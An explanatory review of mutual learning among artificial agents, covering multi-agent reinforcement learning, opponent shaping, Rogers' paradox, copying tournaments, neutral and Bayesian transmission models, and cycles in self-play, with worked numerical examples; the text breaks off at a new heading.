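# How artificial agents train one another: evidence from distributed AI, artificial life and models of cultural evolution

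## What it means for artificial agents to train one another

Mutual training among artificial agents is any process in which the behaviour, data or rewards of some agents change what others learn, with influence running in both directions or around a group. An agent here is a program or robot that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and may change its behaviour with experience. Two chess programs that improve by playing each other are training one another, and so are language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) that read and reuse each other's notes. Researchers came to the subject from engineering, computer simulations of living things and population genetics, and they still do not share one vocabulary.

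In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, a survey of machines that learn to work together, Panait and Luke note that their field has no agreed definition of "agent". They define it broadly as a computational mechanism that is highly autonomous and acts on information from its environment. Their recurring example is a team of robots that look for rock samples and carry them back to a base. A simplified version with invented numbers is enough to show most of the basic ideas.

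### One robot

Suppose a single robot carries samples from a field to a depot across a river. The trip takes ten minutes by a narrow bridge or fifteen by a wide ford. The robot's environment is everything outside it that it can sense or affect, and its policy is the rule by which it picks a crossing from what it observes. After each trip it receives a reward, a number that is higher for shorter trips. Learning is any change in its behaviour that comes from experience. If the robot tries both crossings, keeps track of the rewards and gradually comes to favour the better one, it is doing reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward.

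The usual formal version is the Markov decision process, which Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, define by four things: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. A policy maps states to actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward. Q-learning, a classic method for finding it, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. After an action that brings reward r and leads to state s′, the program corrects the entry:

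Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets how fast the estimates move, γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much weight later rewards get, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in the new state. The table provably converges on the right values if the settings are suitable and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time. They do for the lone robot, so it has nothing more to learn once it has learned to take the bridge.

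### Two robots

Suppose a second robot, B, joins the first, A, on the same job. If both use the bridge, they block each other and each trip takes 20 minutes. The ford has room for both. When B takes the bridge on a fraction p of its trips, A's average trip takes 10 + 10p minutes by the bridge and 15 by the ford, so A should prefer the bridge if p is below one half and the ford if p is above it. A's best choice therefore depends on B's policy, and game theory calls it a best response to that policy.

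If B's policy never changes, this causes no trouble. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* that once the parameters of all the other agents are fixed, their choices become part of the transition function, and the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. B is then part of the river, like a gate that is sometimes shut. Panait and Luke exclude such cases from their survey because they count a single learner among fixed partners as single-agent learning.

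The difficulty starts when B learns too. Suppose both robots have been queuing at the bridge and B switches to the ford. A's trips drop from twenty minutes to ten, although neither A's behavior nor the river has changed. More generally, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the objective environment stay the same, and that the convergence guarantees of single-agent methods then no longer hold. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for multi-agent reinforcement learning, where the environment may be stationary in principle and still look unstable to each learner. The effect is stronger the less the agents know about one another's policies.

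A changing partner also poses a different problem from changing weather, because B responds to A's choice of crossing and A then responds to B, whereas rain is unaffected by either robot. Two robots that learn in exactly the same way could leave the bridge together, find it empty and return to it together, indefinitely. Small random differences will often break this cycle, so that one robot keeps using the bridge and the other the ford. Learning can therefore still succeed when the guarantee is lost. But Panait and Luke stress that an agent's adaptation can change the environment in a way that makes that same adaptation wrong, which violates the basic assumptions of most traditional learning methods.

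Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the known remedies by sophistication. A could ignore the problem and treat B's traffic as random noise. It could forget, giving weight only to recent trips. It could prepare responses to particular kinds of partner, or build a model of B from observation. In the most sophisticated remedy, which they call theory of mind, A allows for the possibility that B is also modelling A.

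### Three channels

So far B has influenced A only by being in the way. This is the least demanding of the three channels through which agents can train each other, because B does not have to know that A exists.

Agents can still teach each other a great deal by posing challenges for each other. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine a solitaire game on a 19 by 19 grid, where the aim is to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The player solves it by lining the edge with stones. Adding an opponent who places white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues call the resulting series of self-generated challenges an autocurriculum, and they warn that it may only cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a recent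 version, *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and Persson (2026) use language models to write both training environments and policies as program code, with the environment designer and the policy designer as opponents in a zero-sum game. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes systems such as EvoEnv, in which a single model both builds the tasks and solves them, and both jobs update the same parameters. Whether that counts as agents training one another or as one agent practising alone depends on where one draws the boundary of an agent.

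The second channel is passing on knowledge. Suppose A has found a rich patch of rock to the north. B might follow A there and learn by example, or A might send a signal advising B to go north. A could also send a log of its trips for B to train on. An engineer could copy A's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a learning program's behaviour) into B. Or A could leave a note in a file that both robots read. These methods differ in what they require of the receiver. Zhao and Rabinovich (2026), in *SESiL*, distinguish imitation, instruction by an experienced agent, and a looser kind of learning in which the observer adapts what it has seen to its own needs. They study agents that can recognise a useful skill in another agent but cannot absorb it. Their agents are image classifiers, each trained on a few categories. When two of them select each other, a merging procedure combines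 their networks into two offspring with an imperfect mixture of both parents' skills. More copying does not always help, and in a well-known model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers it brings the population no gain at all.

Steering, the most demanding channel, means that A picks its actions for their effect on what B will learn. Suppose B currently favours the bridge. A's best immediate reply is the ford, which takes fifteen minutes. If A uses the bridge anyway, the crowding makes each of its trips five minutes longer than at the ford until B learns that the ford is faster. Once B switches, A has the bridge to itself and each trip is five minutes shorter than at the ford. A therefore saves time overall if it makes more trips after B switches than before, but B's trips take longer than if A had used the ford from the start.

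*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a learning rule. Two agents have parameters θ¹ and θ², and V¹ is the first agent's expected return. A naive learner adjusts θ¹ to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²), treating θ² as fixed. The paper's learner instead raises V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the other agent's next learning step. Since that step depends partly on θ¹, the first agent can influence it. Researchers call this opponent shaping, though the "opponent" may be a partner and the result may benefit both. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports that language models led other learners into exploitable play in competitive games and into better coordination in cooperative ones.

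One act can use more than one channel. A robot that advertises the northern patch passes on knowledge and may, with the same signal, be clearing the bridge for itself. Asking whether A would have acted the same way if B could not learn helps distinguish steering from the other channels. A robot has no reason to keep blocking if its partner will never learn to leave the bridge.

### Where learned behaviour comes from and where it is kept

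Researchers of human culture classify transmission by how the two parties are related. *Context congruence*, a study of associative learning in cultural evolution, explains the terms, which come from the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman. Vertical transmission is from one generation to biologically related members of a later one, oblique transmission is from older to younger individuals who are unrelated, and horizontal transmission is between members of the same generation. If A and B exchange what they have learned, the transmission is horizontal. If a newer robot trains on A's old logs, it is oblique. If engineers build the newer robot out of A's own network, A is something like its parent. Usage is loose, and many studies count oblique transmission as vertical. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) at one point calls transmission from parent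 to child horizontal.

The analogy is harder to apply to inheritance. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* quotes Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, who counted as cultural any trait that people learn "by any process of nongenetic transmission". A child has to learn French even if its mother speaks it, but a copied neural network inherits whatever its source had learned, because the same parameters hold both its innate makeup and what it has learned. Copying parameters is therefore both a kind of inheritance and a way of passing on learned behaviour, and the better term depends on the question being asked.

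The other distinction is where an agent stores what it learns. Cook and colleagues separate in-weights learning, which changes a network's parameters through training, from in-context learning, in which the parameters stay frozen and only the agent's internal state changes as it observes and acts. They compare the first to acquiring skills and the second to acquiring knowledge. In both of their set-ups, a new generation learns alongside frozen members of the previous one. Each learner therefore has a stationary environment, so agents can pass on knowledge without the changing environment that two simultaneous learners create. In the in-weights version, every generation also starts from random parameters and can learn from its predecessors only by watching them.

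Present-day language model agents can also store information outside the network. *CoEvolve* (2026) describes agents that adapt through components that last from task to task, such as saved memories and the organisation of a team's work. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* describes two routes of transmission between models, from an earlier base model to a later one and from agent to agent in context. A saved note can change B's behaviour on its next trip, and someone can read or delete the note. A change in parameters usually takes more training and is harder to inspect, and every copy of the network includes it.

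### Three research traditions

Twenty-two people met at Endicott House in June 1980 for the first workshop on distributed AI. Davis (1980), in *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI*, describes their interest in problems poorly suited to a single machine, such as handling data from a sensor network that produces too much to send to one place. They wanted many problem solvers to work as a team. In the contract net, which Randall Davis developed with Reid Smith, a machine whose task was too large broadcast pieces of it, idle machines bid for them, and the first machine awarded each piece to the bid it judged most suitable. Bond and Gasser (2014), in *Readings in Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, reprint an article in which Smith and Davis distinguish sharing tasks from sharing partial results. Nils Nilsson of SRI International answered the objection that nobody had yet built even one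 artificial intelligence. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system might have to consist of loosely coupled parts anyway, and that methods for reasoning about another system's plans should help a system reason about its own. Davis assumed that the machines would help one another, and most of the projects concerned planning and coordination rather than learning. Panait and Luke attribute the later interest in learning to the difficulty of programming such teams by hand.

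Artificial life began with a problem in biology. Christopher Langton, who named the field, points out in *Artificial Life* that biologists have only one example of life to generalise from, and he proposes making others inside computers to study "life-as-it-could-be". He thought AI had gone wrong by pursuing intelligent solutions under central control. He wanted lifelike behaviour to arise from many simple parts acting in parallel, and he cared more about the continuing process than about any final state. He also learned from the theory of computation that the only way to find out what some machines will do is to run them. Much of the evidence on populations that adapt to each other therefore consists of simulation runs.

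Cultural evolution theory dates from two mathematical models that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman published in 1973. Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024), in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*, a history that Feldman co-wrote, trace the work to public claims that genes determine intelligence. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman wanted to know how much of the likeness between relatives might come from learning instead. Their first model tracked the average and spread of a trait over time, and the variety in the population depended on the balance between vertical and oblique transmission. From 1978, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson added more psychology, including a preference for copying the majority. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the framework to machines, which now produce cultural traits, pass them on and affect which ones spread.

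Early researchers in that tradition also faced a problem that affects all the evidence about machines, which is that a correlation cannot show who taught whom. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* recounts a survey in which Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues compared students with their parents (203 students) and with two friends each (98 students). The correlation with parents was highest for religion, at 0.57, and reached 0.32 for politics. But parents and children share a home and a neighbourhood as well as genes, and people tend to choose friends who already resemble them.

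### Kinds of evidence

With artificial agents, a researcher can often run the same world twice, once with the partner learning and once with its policy frozen. What a study can establish depends largely on how close it can get to that comparison.

In a mathematical model the comparison is easy, since the modeller can remove any term from the equations. The results hold for agents that meet the assumptions, and real agents may not. Simulated evolution and reinforcement learning experiments allow the same comparison with behaviour that nobody specified in advance, but the experimenter chooses the world and the measure of success. An arms race or a tradition that appears in a small grid may depend a good deal on the grid. Robot experiments add faulty sensors and real collisions, but they are slow and expensive, which tends to keep groups small and runs short.

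Language model experiments use the kind of agent that companies now deploy. These models were trained on many human accounts of teaching, bargaining and cheating, so researchers have to distinguish what a model learned from its partner from what a slight prompt could have brought out anyway. Records from outside the laboratory involve real tasks and stakes but usually lack a frozen partner for comparison. If two agents in these records behave alike, they may have copied each other, or they may run on the same underlying model.

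## Mathematical models of when copying others helps

Social learning means learning from the behaviour or products of other agents, not alone. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) used a short calculation to show that a population that can copy need not do better than one that cannot, even though copying saves the copier the effort of finding things out. In a dispute about human evolution, some sociobiologists had argued that culture must on average be useful, because natural selection would otherwise have removed the capacity for it. Rogers tested this argument on an imaginary species that he called the snerdwump.

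### Rogers' paradox

Suppose the rock-collecting robots need to know which of many patches currently holds good rock. An individual learner loses c by surveying the field but always finds the right patch, which is worth b. A copier loses nothing and goes where a randomly chosen robot of the previous generation went. Between generations, the good patch moves with probability u, making every old answer wrong. This is a simplified form of Rogers' model, close to the one in *Model 18*, an online tutorial on the evolution of social learning.

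Let q be the share of copiers and r the chance that a copier is right. A copier is right if the patch has stayed put and the robot it copied was right. That robot was an individual learner with probability 1 − q, and then certainly right, or another copier with probability q, and then right with probability r. Once r has settled,

r = (1 − u) [(1 − q) + qr]

and solving for r gives

r = (1 − u)(1 − q) / [1 − (1 − u)q]

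Take u = 0.1 and c/b = 0.3. An individual learner then earns 0.7b whatever the others do. A copier's earnings depend on how many other copiers there are:

| Share of copiers (q) | Copier earns | Individual learner earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.90b | 0.70b | 0.70b |
| 0.25 | 0.87b | 0.70b | 0.74b |
| 0.50 | 0.82b | 0.70b | 0.76b |
| 0.74 | 0.70b | 0.70b | 0.70b |
| 0.90 | 0.47b | 0.70b | 0.50b |

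If robots that earn more leave more offspring, and offspring inherit their parent's way of learning, copying spreads as long as copiers earn more than surveyors. It stops spreading when rb = b − c, which gives r = 0.7. Putting that into the formula gives 0.9(1 − q) = 0.7(1 − 0.9q), so q = 0.2/0.27, or about 0.74. About three in four robots now copy, yet the population earns the same as it did before any of them copied. Later writers call this Rogers' paradox.

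The population's average payoff rises at first, peaking at 0.76b when about 47% of the robots copy. But a copier still earns more than an individual learner at that point, so copying keeps spreading, and each new copier makes it more likely that the next will pick up outdated information. *Model 18* compares copiers to scrounging birds that eat what others have found. In its simulation of 10,000 agents, individual learners succeed only half the time and the environment changes in about one generation in ten. Copiers fluctuate around 80% of the population, because their share falls when the environment changes and recovers while it is stable.

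Rogers' own version differs in that the environment has only two states, so an outdated behaviour can be right by luck, and a wrong one is as harmful as a right one is beneficial. The same expression then gives a copier's expected benefit as a fraction of b. Rogers also calculated how slowly the environment must change for a population to copy heavily and still behave appropriately. If 90% of individuals copy and the correlation between behaviour and environment is 0.9, changes must be 162 generations apart on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans. If the environment changed much more slowly than that, selection would favour inborn behaviour over learning of any kind.

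Le (2026), in *The forces at hand*, asks whether social learning can cause evolution to keep behaviour open to learning. Each individual in the model has a string of settings, some inherited and some left open. If a learner gets each open setting right with probability p, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ. With ten open settings, that is about one chance in a thousand for coin-flip guesses and about one in three with good social information (p = 0.9). Copying therefore makes leaving settings open much less of a disadvantage. But because p cannot exceed 1, an extra open setting is better than a correct inherited one only if the environment changes.

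### Replies to the paradox

Rogers listed four things that his model ignored: successful individuals may be more likely to be copied, learners may favour useful behaviour, they may improve on what they copy, and they may choose how to learn according to the information available. Most replies to the paradox add one or more of these to the model.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a learner that copies first, checks the result and learns alone only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. If every robot learns this way, all of them end each generation at the right patch, so copying fails only when the right patch has just moved. Each robot loses c in one generation out of ten and earns b − uc on average, or 0.97b. A pure copier among them would earn 0.9b and an individual learner 0.7b, so neither can invade. Enquist and colleagues found that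 critical learning remains stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or social learning reduces the payoff much more than individual learning does.

This solution works only if checking lowers a learner's payoff by a small amount. Suppose every check lowers it by 0.1b. Critical learners then earn 0.87b, but a pure copier among them earns 0.9b, so pure copiers spread until they make up a third of the population and everyone earns about 0.86b, still well above 0.7b. If every check lowers the payoff by 0.21b, the gain disappears and the paradox returns. A robot can quickly see whether a patch holds rock, but a copied belief about next year's weather is harder to check.

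Biased copying helps for a different reason. If copiers could tell which robots had done well in the last generation, they would have someone right to follow as long as one individual learner remained. Their chance of being right would stay at 0.9 however many copiers there were. But copiers would then always do better than individual learners, and selection would remove individual learners until none were left. The next time the patch moved, every robot would be wrong about its location and none would be searching for it. Biased copying can also fail because of how the learner itself works. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes simulated populations of 200 agents that differ in how much of their environment they can represent. Selection for social learning was strongest at intermediate capacity, and copying was harmful in some conditions.

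When improvements accumulate across generations, the individual learner's payoff no longer limits what a copier can gain. Suppose each generation copies the skill of the last and adds one step, and that with probability u the environment changes and wipes out everything except the newest step. The average level L then satisfies L = 1 + (1 − u)L, so L = 1/u. With u = 0.1, the average is ten steps, compared with one for a lone learner. If each generation retains only four fifths of what it copies, the average falls to 3.6.

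Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out that accumulation of this kind is rare in nature, and that most animal culture is behaviour an individual could have learned alone. Among people it is easy to find. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* analyses contests in which entrants could read and reuse one another's code. At least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries, and half of all entries were nearly identical to the current leader's. Scores were public, so entrants could easily tell whom to copy.

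### The social learning strategies tournament

Models like these compare two or three strategies that the modeller thought of in advance. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) describes a computer tournament that aimed to compare a wider range. It offered a first prize of €10,000 and received 104 entries.

Each entry was a set of rules for an agent in a population of 100. Agents could learn 100 behaviours. The payoffs came from an exponential distribution, so most were low and a few were very high, and each payoff could change in any round. An agent had three moves. Innovate revealed the payoff of a random behaviour that was new to the agent. Observe revealed, with some error, what another agent was doing and what it earned. Exploit performed a known behaviour and was the only move that earned a payoff. Agents died with probability 1/50 per round, and those with higher lifetime earnings were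 more likely to produce the replacement. A strategy's score was its average share of the population late in the simulation. Entries first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together under a wide range of conditions.

Copying dominated the tournament, which the organisers had not expected. They had attached no greater penalty to Innovate than to Observe. Strategies that did a larger share of their learning by observing tended to score higher, and the top two entries learned almost entirely that way. Those two still did well when copying was full of errors and even when observers learned nothing useful about payoffs. When the organisers rewrote the winner, discountmachine, so that it could only innovate, it came last among the finalists. Yet 53% of all Observe moves in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it saw something it already knew.

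Copying did well in the tournament because agents mostly performed the best behaviour they knew, so copiers saw behaviours that others had already filtered. If payoffs are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, an innovator who learns a random behaviour gets 1 on average. A copier gets 1.5 on average from an agent that performs the better of two behaviours, and about 2.3 from one that performs the best of five. In Rogers' model, an individual learner knows only one behaviour at a time and so has nothing to filter, which is a large part of why copying does so much better in the tournament.

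Timing mattered as well. Strong entries learned in short bursts when payoffs fell, and spent the rest of their time exploiting. The two best also discounted old information with the formula

expected payoff = w(1 − p)ⁱ + m[1 − (1 − p)ⁱ]

where w is the payoff the agent learned of i rounds ago, p is its estimate of how often payoffs change, and m is its estimate of the average payoff. If w = 5, m = 1 and p = 0.1, then after ten rounds the agent values the behaviour at only about 2.4.

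Something like the paradox still appeared. Rendell reports a strong inverse relation between how well a strategy did in competition and how much its agents earned when every agent used it. Agents using the winning strategies relied partly on discoveries by agents using other strategies. A population that mixed copying with innovation could earn more, but agents that almost always copied could invade it and lower its average earnings.

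Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, reran the ten finalists to measure their effect on the population's knowledge. When more than about 70% of learning was social, the population as a whole usually knew all 100 behaviours, and knowledge could last for hundreds of generations. Most agents nevertheless performed the same one or two behaviours, while the others remained available for when payoffs changed. These results are correlations across runs that differed in several settings at once, though further simulations with a single strategy supported a causal interpretation.

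In Rendell and colleagues' model, much of the population's knowledge came from copying errors. An agent that miscopied picked up a random behaviour, which could be new to the population. When the researchers removed these errors and left agents no way to learn except from one another, the population's knowledge fell to almost nothing.

### Copying at random

All of these models assume that some behaviours are better than others. The neutral copying model, which cultural researchers borrowed from population genetics, drops that assumption to show what copying alone would produce. Each of N agents copies the variant of a randomly chosen member of the previous generation with probability 1 − μ, and invents a variant that nobody has had before with small probability μ.

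If agents invent no new variants, each variant's expected share of the next generation equals its current share. Random sampling makes the actual share fluctuate until one variant has taken over. A variant's probability of taking over equals its current share, so a habit held by one agent in a population of 1,000 has a 1/1,000 probability of becoming universal through chance alone.

Invention keeps up the variety. Let F be the chance that two random agents hold the same variant. They match if neither invented and they either copied the same agent or copied two agents who already matched:

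F = (1 − μ)² [1/N + (1 − 1/N)F]

For large N and small μ, this gives F ≈ 1/(1 + θ), where θ = 2Nμ. A standard result from population genetics is that about θ/k variants have exactly k holders, as long as k is small compared with N. With 1,000 agents and μ = 0.005, θ is 10, so about ten variants are expected to have one holder, five to have two and one to have ten, while a handful of common variants account for most of the population. If the number of variants is plotted against k on logarithmic scales, the points for small k lie close to a straight line.

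Researchers use this curve as a baseline, and data from a wiki that AI agents share fit it. But a good fit is weak evidence that the agents copy at random, because preferences that differ between agents or change often can average out to much the same curve. A poor fit is more informative, since it means that something besides random copying and invention affected the data.

### Chains of Bayesian learners

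In the neutral model a variant passes from agent to agent unchanged, but learners have to infer languages and skills from what they observe. A child, for example, hears sentences and has to work out the grammar behind them. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied a chain of learners in which each one sees only data that the previous one produced. They proved that what is learned late in a long chain reflects the learners' own expectations, regardless of where the chain started.

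Let h stand for a hypothesis, such as a grammar, and d for the data a learner sees. All learners share a prior p(h), the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing anything, and they agree on p(d|h), the probability that a speaker with hypothesis h produces data d. A learner who sees d computes the posterior by Bayes' rule, p(h|d) = p(d|h)p(h)/p(d). It picks a hypothesis at random with those probabilities and then produces data for the next learner. The chance that a teacher with hypothesis h has a pupil with hypothesis h′ is therefore

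T(h′|h) = Σ_d p(h′|d) p(d|h)

Now suppose the teacher's hypothesis is distributed according to the prior. The pupil's distribution is

Σ_h T(h′|h) p(h) = Σ_d p(h′|d) Σ_h p(d|h) p(h) = Σ_d p(h′|d) p(d) = p(h′)

so the pupil's hypothesis follows the prior too. Once the chain has reached the prior it stays there. If there are finitely many hypotheses and a pupil may end up with any of them whatever its teacher held, the theory of Markov chains guarantees that no other distribution has this property and that the chain approaches it from any starting point.

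A small example with two hypotheses shows how fast this happens. Hypothesis A has a prior probability of 0.7 and hypothesis B has 0.3. Each learner sees one signal, a or b, which matches the teacher's hypothesis 90% of the time.

- The overall chance of signal a is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.
- A learner who sees a picks A with probability 0.63/0.66 ≈ 0.955, and one who sees b picks A with probability 0.07/0.34 ≈ 0.206.
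- A teacher with A therefore has a pupil with A with probability 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.206 ≈ 0.880.
- A teacher with B has a pupil with A with probability 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 ≈ 0.281.

In the long run, moves from A to B must balance moves from B to A. If π is the long-run share of A, then 0.120π = 0.281(1 − π), which gives π = 0.7. If the chain starts with a teacher who holds B, the chance of finding A is 0.28 after one step, 0.45 after two and 0.65 after five. With 1% noise instead of 10%, the long-run share is still 0.7, but the gap between the chance of finding A and that share shrinks by only about 5% per generation instead of 40%.

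The theorem assumes that learners sample from the posterior. If they choose the likelier hypothesis instead, learners in this example believe the signal, and the long-run shares are 50/50. If the noise rises to 40%, they choose A whatever they see. Fresh evidence also matters when learners sample. If B is true and half of them take their signal from the world instead of from a predecessor, A's long-run share drops from 0.7 to 0.4. The same loss of contact with original data occurs in model collapse, the deterioration of language models trained on other models' output.

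### What a neural network adds

In Rogers' model, copiers acquire a behaviour either completely or not at all, and the model doesn't specify how they learn it. Cox and Adams (2026), in *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, object that this leaves inheritance and variation as black boxes, and they build a model in which both happen through ordinary learning.

Each agent in Cox and Adams's model is a single artificial neuron with two adjustable weights. Its two inputs are mixtures of the same two hidden signals, and it can learn weights that recover one signal or the other. One signal is easier to find because its values depart further from a bell curve. When 100 agents learned alone from random starting weights, 70 recovered the easier signal and 30 the harder one. Cox and Adams then let the agents communicate. At each step, an agent was equally likely to learn from the inputs or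 to adjust its weights towards the output of another agent picked at random.

Every group then converged on the easier solution, including one that started with two agents at each solution. The neutral model would have given the harder solution an even chance in that group. That model omits the learning that agents continue to do from the world while they learn from others, which favours whatever is easy to learn. Ease of learning therefore acts somewhat like the prior in a Bayesian chain.

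Cox and Adams next assumed that the harder solution was the more useful one, and added a factor they call Light. Light multiplies a pupil's rate of learning by a(cos φ)ᵇ, where φ is the angle between the teacher's weights and the harder solution, and a and b are constants (this b is unrelated to Rogers' benefit). With a = 2 and b = 5.5, a single agent at the harder solution drew 99 agents to it from the easier one, where they had started.

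This is less surprising than it looks. The two solutions lie at right angles, and the cosine of a right angle is zero, so a teacher exactly at the easier solution has no influence, while the pioneer teaches at double the normal rate. The other 99 agents therefore hardly hold one another back. The modellers also decided which solution was useful and built that knowledge into the learning rule. Cox and Adams suggest that Light could stand for prestige, trust or science, but their agents cannot earn any of these. The simulation still shows that a strong enough preference for good teachers can overcome both the majority's numbers and the fact that its solution is easier to learn. Cox and Adams also conclude that accurate copying matters less for cumulative culture than this preference combined with continued learning from the world. In their model, new solutions come from individual learning,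 whereas the tournament's copiers relied heavily on mistakes to produce them.

### Where software agents break the assumptions

Software can copy without error, unlike the animals in these models. This greatly helps cumulative improvement because nothing is lost between generations, but it also removes the copying errors that gave the tournament's pure copiers new behaviour. If each agent in a Bayesian chain passes on its hypothesis directly, instead of data for the next agent to interpret, the chain never moves towards the prior. Every agent holds the first agent's belief, whether or not it is true. Agents that learn from one another's text are closer to the original chain, because they have to interpret what they read.

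A software archive can also preserve a behaviour that no running agent uses, whereas in the models a behaviour disappears when its last holder dies or drops it. But invention may be less varied among software agents than in the models. In the neutral model every invention is unique, and in Rogers' model individual learners all find the right answer. Agents that run on the same underlying model are likely to come up with the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may explore little more than one would.

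Rogers' equilibrium also depends on selection among individuals. If one company runs all the robots, it can set the share of copiers at 47% and get the payoff of 0.76b. It can do better by sending out one robot to survey and broadcast the answer within the same generation. With 100 robots, the average payoff is then b − c/100, or 0.997b. The paradox returns when the agents have different owners, because each owner would rather let someone else do the survey.

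The last assumption, shared by all these models, is that the environment alone determines whether a behaviour is right, so a patch of rock is as rich for the hundredth robot as for the first. Rogers warned that his model was probably a poor guide to social behaviour, where success depends on what others are doing. For example, advice to take the bridge across the river is good only while few robots follow it.

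## Mathematical models of agents that learn against each other

When an agent's success depends on what other agents do, and those agents are also learning, their behaviour may never settle. A model of two players who each adjust a single number is enough to show how this happens.

### Two learners that circle

In matching pennies, players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins a penny from B if the coins match, and B wins one from A if they differ. Let a be the amount by which A's probability of heads exceeds one half, and b the same for B. A's expected winnings per round are 4ab, and B's are −4ab. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The only one in this game is a = b = 0, where both players toss fair coins.

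Suppose both players repeatedly adjust their probabilities in the direction that raises their own winnings. The slope of 4ab in a is 4b, and the slope of −4ab in b is −4a, so with step size δ the updates are

a ← a + 4δb

b ← b − 4δa

If B favours heads, A shifts towards heads. B then shifts towards tails, A follows, and B shifts back. One step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, a² + b², by 1 + 16δ². The players therefore spiral outwards with steps of any finite size, though they would circle at a constant distance if the steps were infinitely small. With δ = 0.05, a lap takes about 32 steps. If A starts at 60% heads and B at 50%, then by step 86 one of them is playing the same side every time, and the other can exploit this completely.

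Foerster and colleagues found similar instability in repeated matching pennies, where players can also react to the previous round. They trained 50 pairs of naive learners, which treat the other player as fixed. No pair ended at the equilibrium, and most drifted to nearly deterministic play.

### Skill and cycles

A set of trained programs may have no best member if, as in rock-paper-scissors, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate such cycles from differences in skill. They write φ(v, w) for the margin by which agent v beats agent w, so φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). It is cyclic if each agent's margins average to zero over the population. They proved that every game described by such a φ is the sum of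 a transitive game and a cyclic one.

The split is easy to calculate for a small population. An agent's rating is its average margin against every agent, including itself, and the cyclic part is what remains of each margin after subtracting the difference between the two agents' ratings. Suppose A beats B by 7 points, B beats C by 7, and C beats A by 1. A's rating is (0 + 7 − 1)/3 = 2, B's is 0 and C's is −2.

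| Match | Margin | Difference in rating | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| B against C | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| C against A | 1 | −4 | 5 |

C has the lowest rating but beats the program with the highest rating. Skill in this sense means average success against a particular set of opponents, so the ratings also depend on which programs are in the population. If half of the population were copies of B and the rest were divided equally between A and C, A's rating would rise to 3.25 without any change in A.

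The formula also shows when beating the current opponent is progress. Suppose v beats w and takes its place, and let c(v, w) be the cyclic part of the margin. Then

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

If the cyclic part is zero everywhere, v's winning margin over w equals the gain in rating, and v does better than w by that same amount against every third agent. Otherwise, a win shows a gain in rating only if the margin is larger than c(v, w). A's win over B meets this condition, because 7 is more than 5, but C's win over A does not. A training process that accepted any winner would go from B to A to C and back to B, with a win at each step.

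Self-play, which trains an agent against current or past copies of itself, can fall into this pattern even when the agent changes gradually. In the disc game of Balduzzi and colleagues, each agent is a point in the plane and φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. An agent at w improves fastest against itself by moving in the direction (w₂, −w₁), which is at right angles to w. Apart from the step size, this is the matching pennies update. Each version beats the one before, but a version that has moved more than halfway around the origin loses to the first. Simulated evolution with competing populations can stall in similar cycles.

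In games where skill dominates, self-play has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent. The Elo system, used to rate chess players, treats the chance of winning as an S-shaped function of the rating difference. Under this model, an agent that beats its opponent 99% of the time gets a learning signal about 25 times weaker than it would against an equal. Self-play avoids this by keeping the opponent equal. Most real games mix skill with cycles, according to *A-PSRO* (2023), and learners that follow gradients often stall in the cyclic part. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends this split between skill and cycles to all two-player games, including those in which both players can gain.

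Balduzzi and colleagues address this by improving a population instead of a single agent. They keep old agents and train new ones against a mixture of them. This method greatly outperformed self-play in two games about dividing limited resources. But examining a finite set of agents can't rule out a remaining cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the better move.

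### Learning that anticipates the other learner

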